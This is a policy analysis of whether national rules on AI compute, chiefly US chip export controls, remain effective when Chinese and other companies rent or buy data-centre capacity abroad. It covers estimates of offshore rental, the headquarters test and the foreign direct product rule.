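# Whether national rules on AI compute can work when data-centre capacity can be bought abroad

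## What is a national rule on AI compute, and how is capacity bought abroad?

A national rule on AI compute is a law or official decision by which one government controls the processing capacity used for artificial intelligence. It may set who can buy chips, who must report on their use, or how many data centres can be built. "Compute" means both the capacity that trains and runs AI models and the amount of it that a project uses. Governments regulate compute largely because it is the most tangible part of the AI business. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists compute, data and algorithms as the three technical inputs to AI. Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to share, but chips are physical objects from a very concentrated supply chain, so officials can count them and sellers can withhold them. A large cluster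 of chips also draws enough power to be hard to hide.

A company that cannot get capacity at home, or dislikes the conditions attached to it, can often rent, buy or build the same capacity in another country and use it over a network. Offshore capacity is data-centre computing that a company uses but that is located outside the country whose rule is in question. Whether it defeats the rule depends on what the government wanted to achieve and which part of the arrangement its law can apply to.

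### Chips, clusters and distance

An AI chip is a processor built for the calculations of AI models; Nvidia's data-centre GPUs are the best-known kind. Developers need many of them because a single chip would take too long to train a large model. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The cloud company Verda lists the GPU in Nvidia's GB300 system at 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At that rate, one chip would need 4 × 10^9 seconds, or about 127 years, to reach the threshold. Ten thousand chips would need less than five days at their theoretical peak, though real runs fall well short of the peak and take longer. The largest developers have far more than ten thousand. Morales (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*, put SpaceXAI's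 total at close to 1.44 million once the new chips are installed, with a 1.2-gigawatt power plant to run them.

In training, the process of making a model, chips divide the work, adjust the model's internal numbers, exchange results and go on to the next adjustment, many thousands of times over. A slow link between chips leaves expensive hardware idle, which is why, as Sastry and colleagues explain, developers usually concentrate a cluster in a large data centre. The owner's distance from the cluster hardly matters, because a run takes the same number of weeks when an engineer starts it from another continent.

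Inference, the running of a finished model to answer requests, can by contrast be spread over many sites, because each copy of a model needs only a small group of chips and the copies do not depend on each other. The main concern with distance is the user's wait. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a data centre 10,000 kilometres away adds roughly a tenth of a second to each round trip. That delay is negligible for a written answer that takes several seconds, but it may be noticeable in a live voice conversation.

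Both training and inference can be done abroad, but training tends to go to a single site and inference to many. To take a frontier training run, the host country (where the data centre stands) needs a great deal of power in one place. Inference can use whatever data-centre space is available.

The difference is shrinking. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data*, reported that clusters of more than 100,000 chips are outgrowing single data centres, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to join sites across regions. Developers are also shifting effort towards inference, by letting a model reason for longer or make repeated attempts at a problem. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that a capability which takes 10^26 training operations in a single-pass design might take only 10^24 in one that relies heavily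 on inference. The figures are illustrative, but the shift towards inference matters here because inference is easier than training to place abroad.

### How US law measures a chip

US export law sorts chips by total processing performance, or TPP. The formula, in the wording of a US tariff notice that the customs broker Gomsa (2026) reposted, is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

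added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. Each of these multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, which makes two operations, hence the 2. Manufacturers' data sheets already count them as two, so in practice one takes the published speed in trillions of operations per second and multiplies it by the bit length. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

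NVIDIA lists its Blackwell Ultra chip at 15 petaFLOPS, or 15,000 trillion operations per second, on 4-bit numbers, which gives 15,000 × 4 = 60,000. At 16 bits, the chip performs 2,500 trillion operations per second, which gives 2,500 × 16 = 40,000. Its total processing performance (TPP) is the higher of these two results, 60,000. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* calculates a TPP of 989.5 × 16 = 15,832 for the older H200.

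In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, set different rules for the two chips. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets an exporter ask for case-by-case review of shipments to China if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and meets a separate limit on memory bandwidth. Faster chips face a presumption of denial.

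TPP measures speed, while the European threshold measures an amount of work, so a small cluster can reach a TPP threshold long before it reaches the European one. The US rule of November 2026 on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad starts at a combined TPP of 12,000,000, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Two hundred Blackwell Ultra chips reach that figure as soon as they are switched on, but they would have to run at their 16-bit peak for more than seven months to perform the 10^25 operations that the European threshold requires.

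### Three aims

Some rules aim to deny computing to a foreign rival, mainly through export controls. The seller needs a licence, which the government can refuse or grant with conditions. Under the January 2026 rule, total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to US customers, and the recipient must screen those who use the chips over a network. Because the buyer of a chip and its user can be different people, the applicant must also submit a list of remote users who are in China or one of seven other listed places, or whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters there.

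Other rules are meant to oversee developers. They let a company use as much compute as it likes, as long as the authorities know about it and the company meets certain duties. These duties apply above a compute threshold, which is a set amount of training computation or installed capacity. Besides the European threshold, there was an American one in Executive Order 14110, which required companies to report at 10^26 operations. The US government has since revoked the order. Ansari notes that both thresholds apply to training and impose no duties on inference.

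Customer checks are a second tool of oversight. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that companies that supply computing should keep records for the state and verify who their customers are, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. They argue that a supplier could probably tell from billing and basic technical data whether a job is large-scale training or inference, and how much compute it has used. The supplier could not tell what data went into the model, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's own code and data.

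The remaining aim is to limit how much anyone builds. A legislature or city council can declare a moratorium on new data centres, a grid operator can refuse connections, and a planning authority can cap permits. Most such limits concern electricity, water or land, and involve AI only because it creates the demand. Some people want these limits in order to slow AI down, and Sastry and colleagues include changing the overall pace of AI progress among the possible uses of compute policy. A single limit can serve both purposes as long as all the building happens in one country.

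### Four ways to get capacity abroad

A government can apply its law to a data centre in another country only if it has a jurisdictional hook, meaning a link to the arrangement. The host government has the plainest hook, location, because it can inspect the building or cut off its power. Other governments can use ownership or the origin of the technology. A headquarters test, for example, treats a company according to where it or its ultimate parent is headquartered, regardless of where it operates. The US foreign direct product rule applies American export law to goods made abroad with US technology, including Nvidia chips made in Taiwan.

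Suppose that a company with its headquarters in country A wants AI chips running in country B. It has four lawful routes.

| Route | Who owns the chips | Who runs them | Governments with a hook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting from a cloud company | The cloud company | The cloud company runs the hardware; the customer runs its own jobs on it | B; the cloud company's home country; A, through the customer; the US, through the chips |
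| Own servers in a leased hall | The customer | The customer or its contractor; the landlord supplies space, power and cooling | B; A, through the customer and its property; the US, through the chips |
| A foreign subsidiary | The subsidiary | The subsidiary, under the parent's direction | B, as over any local company; A, through the parent; the US, through the chips |
| A contract with a foreign company that buys the chips | The foreign company | Usually the foreign company, for the customer | B; the foreign company's home country; A, through the customer; the US, through the chips |

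Renting is the quickest way to get capacity abroad. Heim and colleagues observe that AI developers often use other companies' hardware, because data centres cost a great deal up front and are cheaper per chip at large scale. The customer uses the chips over a network and never takes delivery of them. This is hard to control through export law, because if the cloud company imported the chips years ago for its general business, a licensing officer has no shipment to the new customer to stop. But the cloud company knows who is paying and for how much capacity, so it is the natural company to give a legal duty to check customers. Some developers are cloud companies or have close ties to one, so Heim and colleagues want the duties to cover a company's supply to itself. Otherwise a developer could avoid them by never formally becoming a customer.

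A customer that leases a data-centre hall buys its own servers and has them shipped there, so the exporter has to name the customer as the recipient. This gives an export-control agency a clear opportunity to refuse the export. The landlord is a poor source of information by comparison, because it may know how much electricity the racks draw but little about what they are doing.

A subsidiary is a separate company under the law of the host country, so it can buy servers, hire staff and sign for deliveries in its own name. A seller who checks only the address will take it for a local firm. The headquarters test is meant to deal with this. In guidance of May 31, 2026, BIS (2026) stated that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any entity whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China or another listed country. The law firm Greenberg Traurig adds that this applies even when the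 recipient is located elsewhere, and that the requirement dates from November 2023.

A rule can be in place for years and have little effect. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the guidance came amid questions over whether Chinese AI companies had used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to get Blackwell chips without the necessary licences. The loophole appeared after the US government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce a newer, broader set of chip rules, and some of the confusion was over whether the older requirement still applied.

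The contract route is the hardest to classify. A foreign company with no ownership ties to the customer buys the chips because the customer has promised to pay for their use, perhaps for several years and perhaps for the whole building. This is commercially close to having a subsidiary, since the chips would not be there without the customer, but legally it looks like renting. The company buying the chips passes a headquarters test because it really is Singaporean, Japanese or American. To cover this arrangement, a government has to regulate by who uses the chips, and it then depends on what that company knows and is willing to report.

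The United States has a legal basis for jurisdiction in all four rows because nearly all leading chips are designed or made with US technology. It would lose that basis for chips designed and made without it. Other governments have no equivalent and can rely only on location and ownership.

### Why "works" means something different for each aim

Suppose now that a developer in country A gives up plans for a 50,000-chip cluster at home and puts it in country B.

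Whether A's limit on construction has worked depends on its purpose. In this case it has protected A's electricity grid, because the load is now on another country's grid, but it has not reduced AI computing worldwide, because the same chips are running the same jobs. The leakage rate, which is the share of a reduction at home that an increase abroad offsets, measures how far this happens in general.

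A duty on the developer can still apply after the same move. If A's law requires any company with its headquarters in A to report training runs above some size, the company still has to report. But A may lose the means of checking, because its inspectors cannot enter a data centre in B and the cloud company there may owe A no records. A duty on A's own cloud companies holds up less well, because the developer is no longer their customer. Heim and colleagues concede this about their own proposal, which they say depends on adoption by many countries so that AI work does not migrate to places with laxer oversight.

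When a rule is meant to deny compute to a rival, whether a move abroad undermines it depends on who the developer is. An American company's cluster in Malaysia gives a rival nothing, but a Chinese company that rents a cluster in the same building may get much of what the export ban was meant to deny it. BIS (2026) cited this kind of circumvention, through data centres in third countries, as the reason for its November rule.

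The aims also differ in how much partial success is worth. An export control that leaves a rival with half the computing it wanted, a year late and at a higher price, has achieved much of its aim. A construction limit with a leakage rate of 50% still has half its intended effect. Partial success is worth less for oversight, because regulators cannot assume that the training runs they miss resemble the ones they see, and a developer with something to hide has the most reason to move its work abroad.

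## How much did Chinese AI companies gain from chips hosted abroad?

The US ban on exporting advanced AI chips to China is the largest known case of offshore capacity weakening a national rule. Chinese companies could not import Nvidia's best chips, so they rented them in Malaysia, Indonesia, Japan and elsewhere, which US law allowed until November 2026. Published estimates vary widely, but suggest that rented chips provided about a third of the computing available to Chinese companies. It is harder to say how much this improved their models, because the companies had other ways of keeping up.

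Chinese companies could lawfully rent chips abroad because the licence requirements applied to shipments. A Malaysian or Japanese operator with no Chinese parent could import the chips and rent them to a Chinese customer. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) describes such rental as generally permitted, subject to limits on certain end uses and sanctions-list screening. The "diffusion rule", a broader set of chip rules that the Trump administration dropped in May 2025, would have treated overseas leasing to Chinese customers as a violation, according to TechSpot.

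Chinese companies could also have legally rented chips inside the United States. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, suspects that they preferred third countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily on US soil. Smuggling chips into China, by contrast, was illegal throughout.

### Who bought, hosted and used the chips

ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, made one of the largest deals that reporters have traced. In March 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a South-East Asian firm, to install about 500 Nvidia Blackwell systems in Malaysia. Each system holds 72 chips, or about 36,000 in total, and the hardware would probably cost more than $2.5 billion. ByteDance planned to use the systems for research and development outside China and to serve customers worldwide.

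Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* reports that Aivres, which builds servers around Nvidia chips, would supply the machines to Aolani, which would own and operate them. Nvidia considered the deal lawful as long as the cluster itself complied with export controls. This is an almost pure example of the contract route. Aolani had about $100 million of hardware at the time and was ordering about 25 times as much, and it was not clear who was paying. A company of that size would be unlikely to place such an order without a firm commitment from its customer.

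ByteDance was also considering using more than 7,000 B200 chips (a Blackwell model) in Indonesia. According to a later Wall Street Journal investigation, summarised in *AI: Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen* (Parekh, 2026), ByteDance accounted for nearly 70% of the business of another data-centre company, DayOne, by November 2026.

Tan reports that Tencent, the owner of WeChat, agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. That is $80,000 a chip, compared with about $70,000 a chip for the hardware in ByteDance's Malaysian cluster. The comparison is rough because the two deals may cover different equipment and services, but it suggests that Tencent's rent would roughly cover the price of the machines. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) says Tencent told Reuters that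 its purchases and leases of computing comply with the law, including export controls.

Smaller companies used the same method. Tan writes that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, had access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre and trained AI systems for finance and science on them.

The evidence on Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023, is much less clear. It became Nvidia's largest customer in South-East Asia, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Thairath Online, citing Bloomberg's earlier work with customs data, reports that by November 2025 Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware into Malaysia and Indonesia, or about 136,000 chips, more than half of them Blackwells. Megaspeed rented chips to Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud group.

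The New York Times found that Speedmatrix, a Megaspeed subsidiary, operated Nvidia chips on Alibaba's behalf in a Johor data centre owned by the Malaysian group YTL, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Neither the operator nor the data centre's owner was Chinese.

Epoch AI points out that Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 chips across Megaspeed's sites, 50,000 fewer than Megaspeed had imported. The lower number is the safer guide to what Megaspeed could rent out. Parekh writes that records seen by the Wall Street Journal show Megaspeed arranging to send nearly $12 billion of Nvidia chips to companies in China, but do not show what was delivered. Megaspeed says no verifiable evidence supports the reports about its business. On November 23, 2026, the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other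 South-East Asian entities on the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies it names, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*.

Nvidia knew that its cloud partners outside China had many Chinese customers. Parekh reports that it had asked these partners to keep Chinese customers below a set share of their business, ranging from 30% to 49%. Nvidia would have had little reason to set limits that high unless some partners were near or over them.

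### How much capacity Chinese companies used abroad

No government or company publishes a total, but researchers have estimated it in H100-equivalents, which compare chips by their peak speed on 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's H100 counts as one, and a B200 as about 2.5. The measure does not account for memory, which matters a good deal for inference.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by the analyst Aqib Zakaria, gives the fullest breakdown:

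| Source of compute | Median estimate, H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |

The total is about 2.8 million, of which 1.8 million is inside China. Rental added about 56% to what Chinese companies had at home and made up 36% of everything they could use. Varying rental across its range, with the other rows held at their medians, gives it a share of 25% to 50%. Using Epoch AI's higher median for smuggled chips, 660,000, would lower rental's share only from 36% to 34%.

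Zakaria's rental figure comes from a simulation. He assigned a range of sizes to each cluster that Chinese companies are known or thought to use, drew from those ranges many times, and then applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered access. The largest unknown is a cluster in Johor that ByteDance uses with the American cloud company Oracle.

Documented chips account for at most about a third of the median estimate. The ByteDance–Aolani, Tencent, INF Tech and Megaspeed figures add up to about 139,000 chips, which would be about 350,000 H100-equivalents if every one were a B200 and every Megaspeed chip served a Chinese customer. The rest of the estimate depends on less well-documented projects and on the multiplier.

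King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, set an upper and a lower bound. For the upper bound, she started with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to the end of 2025. She subtracted sales to China and to companies that do not rent out computing, then the capacity that American frontier developers had reserved. After further sorting, about 9 million were left that anyone could rent. Her lower bound, 670,000, is the total of the Chinese rentals revealed by journalists and company disclosures. She thinks the true figure is near the lower bound if those reports are accurate. The upper bound is so much higher because people outside the cloud companies can rule out very little.

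King's low figure and Zakaria's median are fairly close, but both draw on much the same press reports, so neither independently confirms the other. In a second article for ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino started from demand instead. He estimated how many chips China's AI workloads keep busy, allowed for idle machines, and also arrived at 2.8 million. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because his result depends on the assumption that 20% of the whole fleet is working at any moment. At 10% his answer would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million. Corvino says that both articles may be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

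Financial figures also suggest a large offshore business. Nvidia reported $12.4 billion of revenue from China in the six months to July 2026, about 7% of its total. According to Parekh, the short seller Culper Research estimates that Chinese demand drove more than 20% of the previous financial year's revenue once customers outside China are included. Culper profits if Nvidia's share price falls, and the two periods differ, so the comparison is weak evidence for any particular number.

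By November 2026 the rented pool may well have outgrown the figures in the table. A former US official quoted by Parekh puts AI chip imports into Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand at some $80 billion in 2026. At the Aolani price, that would buy more than a million Blackwell chips, or nearly 3 million H100-equivalents. Some of those imports will have gone on to other countries, and many serve American and local customers. But if even a quarter served Chinese companies, that would have added about 700,000 H100-equivalents in a single year.

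Companies had planned more data-centre capacity abroad. Bot Mutiny cites an August 2026 count by the research firm DC Byte, which found 31 data centres of 100 megawatts or more planned in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and two of that size operating. Tan expects much of the region's capacity to serve Chinese customers on five- to seven-year contracts.

Even with rental, China had far less compute than the United States. Chinese companies could use about 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025, on Zakaria's figures, and would have had about 9% without rental. Rhodium Group projects that in 2027 the United States will have six times as much compute as Chinese companies can use, and twelve times as much if Washington shuts off rental, smuggling and sales of Nvidia's H200. Those three channels together supply about half of China's usable compute in the projection,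 so rental accounts for only part of that half.

### Whether the access improved Chinese models

Most of what is known about training abroad comes from people close to the companies, which have confirmed little of it. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) relays a Financial Times report from November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were among the companies training models in South-East Asian data centres. The practice had grown steadily since April of that year, when Washington restricted the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, according to Techzine's *Chinese tech companies train AI models in foreign data centers*. The timing is consistent with tighter limits on chip sales to China pushing work abroad. Tan concludes that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have relied mainly on rented chips in South-East Asia for their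 most advanced models.

Zakaria is more doubtful. He thinks that latency, the delay in sending data over long distances, probably rules out large-scale training on the offshore pool. This seems wrong, because the owner's distance from a cluster hardly affects a training run. The pool's spread over many sites would limit a run, since a million chips in fifty places cannot easily train one model, but a single site with 36,000 Blackwells is already a large training cluster.

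One reader replied to Zakaria that China's restrictions on sending user data abroad probably hinder overseas training more than distance does. Even so, AFP's *Malaysia is verifying media reports that the country is being used* (2025) describes a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of training data. This suggests their company thought the chips there were worth the trouble.

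The most specific evidence concerns Moonshot AI, the Beijing start-up behind the Kimi models. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Moonshot rents the computing it trains on and gives priority to overseas providers. The Business Times reported on November 26, 2026 that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. If development time is inversely proportional to compute, a doubling implies that about half of Moonshot's usable compute is abroad.

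This is a forecast by unnamed people about a complete cut-off, so it should not count as a measured effect. Two reports about Moonshot also complicate it. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* says that when Moonshot approached European cloud companies in the autumn of 2026, it mostly wanted capacity for inference, though it also asked about training clusters. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) cites Bloomberg's description of documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 of these servers inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents. If they are genuine, some of its Nvidia computing was in China, but 32 servers with the usual eight chips each hold only 256 chips.

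Companies also showed how much they valued access to overseas chips when they expected to lose it. The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), a Reuters story of November 12, reported that one major Chinese cloud provider had discussed whether to lock in overseas Nvidia capacity before Washington tightened its rules. Others had asked data-centre operators about reserving capacity, and smaller AI developers were considering approaching large providers in South-East Asia. The account rests on three unnamed people and describes enquiries and internal discussions, but no signed contracts. It is still evidence that the companies had no equally good substitute at home.

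Chips hosted abroad can support training in China even when they are used only for inference, which means answering users' requests. ByteDance has customers all over the world, and if it could not serve them from Malaysia, it would have to use chips in China that could otherwise train models. The benefit is smaller if the chips in China are too old or too slow for training.

### The case that other things mattered more

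DeepSeek is the main counterexample. The company stockpiled Nvidia chips before the US ban, according to Fudzilla, and now works closely with Huawei, which has engineers stationed at DeepSeek's base in Hangzhou. Its V3 model, which drew worldwide attention for its low cost, took 2.788 million chip-hours to train on H800s, an Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could buy legally until October 2023. Two thousand H800s could do that in 58 days, and Chinese customers had bought more than 116,000 of them, so DeepSeek did not need chips in Malaysia for a run of that size.

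Tan suggests that INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells are enough to adjust a frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. The same arithmetic casts doubt on this. At 2.5 H100-equivalents each, the chips could repeat V3's disclosed training run in about three weeks. Corvino adds 50% because he suspects that Chinese developers understate their compute, which would lengthen the run to about a month. Tan may be right about the largest models of 2026, but efficiency does not make rental irrelevant, because efficient methods can make even a small offshore cluster useful.

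Another possible explanation is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a more capable one. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes it as one of the tactics Chinese developers have long relied on. Distillation also makes the evidence from delays harder to interpret. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, missed its November 2026 date for GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). A person familiar with the matter told the Business Times that this was partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved. Meanwhile, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on a model of 750 billion parameters, and says a new design lets it match models three or four times the size. If it does so in practice, better design has made up for much of the missing compute.

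Domestic chips are the weaker half of this case, at least for training. Chinese-made chips are nearly as large a category as rental in Zakaria's table, and Fudzilla reports that companies are moving inference onto them. But Zakaria questions whether these chips reach their advertised speeds, and Corvino expects China to have plenty of compute for inference while the best chips for training stay scarce. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) also reports that researchers found signs of Blackwell chips in Chinese AI models, which is some evidence against the idea that domestic hardware explains the models. The signs don't show whether the chips were rented abroad or smuggled in.

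Rented chips probably mattered more for training than their one-third share of the total suggests. Corvino estimates that China needs only about 128,000 H100-equivalents for dedicated training. ByteDance's Malaysian cluster with Aolani would amount to 90,000, or 70% of that. His estimate is probably too low for late 2026, since he scaled it up from V3, but even if the true figure were several times higher, that one site would still be a substantial part of it.

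Chinese AI companies were so short of compute that chips hosted abroad made a difference. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, written after visits to several Chinese developers, concludes that shortages are holding the industry back, and cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the entire Chinese industry. With so little compute, Chinese developers could hardly have stayed within months of the American frontier without efficient methods and distillation. Another million chips is still a large gain for an industry with this shortage. Some companies gained more than others, since DeepSeek could train on the chips it already had, while Moonshot had tied its release schedule to data centres in other countries.

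## Does a national rule follow a company to its foreign subsidiaries?

A national rule can apply to a company's foreign subsidiaries if it refers to them and if someone under the government's jurisdiction knows who owns them. Since November 2023, US chip controls have required exporters to get a licence before selling advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world. This is probably one reason Chinese companies got so much of their foreign capacity by renting other companies' chips. US rules cover American companies' foreign operations less consistently, and one important proposal covered their foreign branches but did not mention their foreign subsidiaries.

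### The four hooks

International law recognises several grounds for jurisdiction. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) identifies territory as the usual one for data centres. Territorial jurisdiction lets a state regulate what happens on its soil or has substantial effects there. Under the nationality principle, a state can also regulate its own citizens and companies when they act abroad.

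A company normally has the nationality of the country under whose law it was incorporated. A foreign branch is only an office of the same company, so home law applies to it directly. A foreign subsidiary has the host country's nationality, so if the home government wants to control it, it usually gives orders to the parent, which owns the subsidiary's shares and appoints its directors.

The third hook, the headquarters test, depends on who is at the top of the ownership chain. This test alone cannot give the United States authority over a Malaysian company with a Chinese parent, because the company is neither American nor in America. The United States gets that authority from the fourth hook, the origin of the technology.

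BIS's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024) sets out how a foreign-made item's origin can bring it under US export controls. The item must be produced from American technology or software, or by a factory whose main equipment is itself a product of American technology. Coverage then depends on whether the item is of a controlled kind and on where it is going or who will use it. Under the version for advanced chips, as restated in BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, an item is covered only if it meets both a product test and a destination test. Leading chips from Taiwan meet the product test because engineers design them with American software and factories make them with American equipment.

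The destination test has steadily broadened. In October 2022 it covered only China, and BIS added Macau in January 2023. An October 2023 rule added several groups of countries. *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, an alert by the law firm Wiley, notes that this rule also made the test worldwide for goods going to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The test now covers every destination, whoever the customer is. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept this worldwide scope when it repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026.

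### A Malaysian subsidiary orders chips from Taiwan

Suppose a Chinese AI company forms a subsidiary in Malaysia, which orders servers containing 2,000 chips. An American company designed the chips, a Taiwanese factory made them, and they will go from Taiwan to Malaysia without passing through the United States.

Malaysia can claim jurisdiction over the buyer through both territory and nationality, but this helps the United States only if Malaysia chooses to act. China can give orders to the parent company but has little reason to enforce an American export ban. Taiwan can hold the shipment at its own port. The United States has no territorial or nationality claim over the buyer, but the foreign direct product rule gives it authority over the chips.

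The headquarters test determines whether this sale needs a licence. Because the subsidiary's ultimate parent is in China, the seller must apply for one. The requirement depends on both rules. US law applies to a shipment from Taiwan only because of the origin rule, and the subsidiary would have faced the same rules as any other Malaysian customer if there were no headquarters test. Until November 2026, those customers could buy the chips without a licence under the rules that BIS was enforcing.

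| Buyer in Malaysia | Licence needed before November 19, 2026? | Licence needed since? |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary of a Chinese company | Yes | Yes |
| Malaysian-owned company | No | Yes |
| Subsidiary of a Japanese company | No | Yes |
| Subsidiary of an American company | No | No, if the exporter files the required reports |

The last column comes from BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which added a licence requirement for Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk that buyers there will pass chips on. The Chinese subsidiary already needed a licence, but the new requirement makes the older one much easier to enforce. Under the headquarters test alone, an exporter who failed to notice the Chinese parent would ship the goods without any official looking at the sale. Now the exporter has to apply for nearly every buyer in Malaysia,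 so BIS can ask about ownership before the chips leave, and a subsidiary can avoid the question only by passing itself off as American.

In each case the duty is on the seller. A new Malaysian subsidiary may have no assets in the United States for a court to seize, but the American chip designer has its whole business there, and Taiwanese factories and server makers need American tools and customers. The US rule can therefore control what the subsidiary buys even if the subsidiary never obeys an American order.

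### How the headquarters test fell into doubt

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on November 17, 2023, introduced a test based on where a company has its headquarters. Under the rule, officials were to presume approval of applications for countries outside the arms-embargoed group, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent had its headquarters inside the group. BIS's example, in the regulation as it stood in 2024, was a cloud provider headquartered in China that operates in another country.

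US export law puts the most powerful data-centre chips in a category ending in ".a" and weaker ones in a category ending in ".b". According to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 merged the headquarters requirement for ".a" chips, previously in its own paragraph, into a new worldwide licence requirement. GAO, the US Government Accountability Office, reports that companies had until May 15, 2025 to start complying with the rule. That same month, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements.

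An exporter could now argue that the headquarters requirement no longer applied either, since it was part of a provision that BIS had said it would not enforce. This doubt affected only the strongest chips, because the requirement for weaker chips had stayed in its original provision. BIS had announced its policy in a press release without changing the regulation, so readers could not tell from the regulation which parts still applied.

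*BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) reports that on May 12, 2026, the Government Accountability Office decided that the announcement was itself a "rule", which could not formally take effect until BIS had submitted it to Congress. On that view, the worldwide licence requirement was still legally in force for everyone, although BIS had promised not to enforce it. Rosenbaum and Levitt expected the decision to have little practical effect, because the office cannot make BIS enforce anything.

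BIS answered the question on May 31, 2026, stating that the headquarters requirement was older than the AI Diffusion Rule and that the promise not to enforce had never covered sales to companies with Chinese parents. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), dated June 17, confirmed that this applied to the chips and to servers and other products containing them. The inclusion of servers matters because data-centre companies generally buy them complete.

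The answer was legally reasonable but came a year late. During BIS's consultation with companies on its 2022 controls, one commenter complained that only a small group of specialists could follow them, and that others would either break the rules unknowingly or give up lawful sales. BIS disagreed, but by 2026 it had to explain to exporters whether one of its central requirements existed.

The guidance also let existing data centres keep running. Until further notice, it did not require "bona fide operators" who otherwise complied with export law to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing their chips. US export law generally forbids people to use or service goods they know were exported illegally, so without this assurance an operator could have broken the law each time it repaired a server. In *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*, Hogan Lovells interprets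 the assurance as covering data centres that may have received chips without a valid licence. Rosenbaum and Levitt point out that BIS did not define "bona fide operators".

This was close to an amnesty for using the chips, though not for selling them. BIS reminded exporters how to report their own past violations, which Greenberg Traurig, in an alert on Mondaq, took as a possible sign of stricter enforcement. An exporter who had sold Blackwells to a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia during the year of doubt might face a penalty, while the subsidiary could go on training models with them. A rule meant to deny compute to a rival should put stopping the use ahead of punishing the sale. BIS may have felt it had little choice, since an order to switch off chips in Malaysia would have been hard to verify and would have harmed operators who had bought them in good faith.

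### When a listed company owns the subsidiary

The headquarters test covers a type of product, while the Entity List restricts exports to named companies. A listed company can try to buy through an unlisted subsidiary, and BIS issued the Affiliates Rule on September 30, 2025, to prevent this. According to the Federal Register notice suspending the rule, the restrictions would automatically cover any company in which listed companies together own at least 50%, directly or indirectly.

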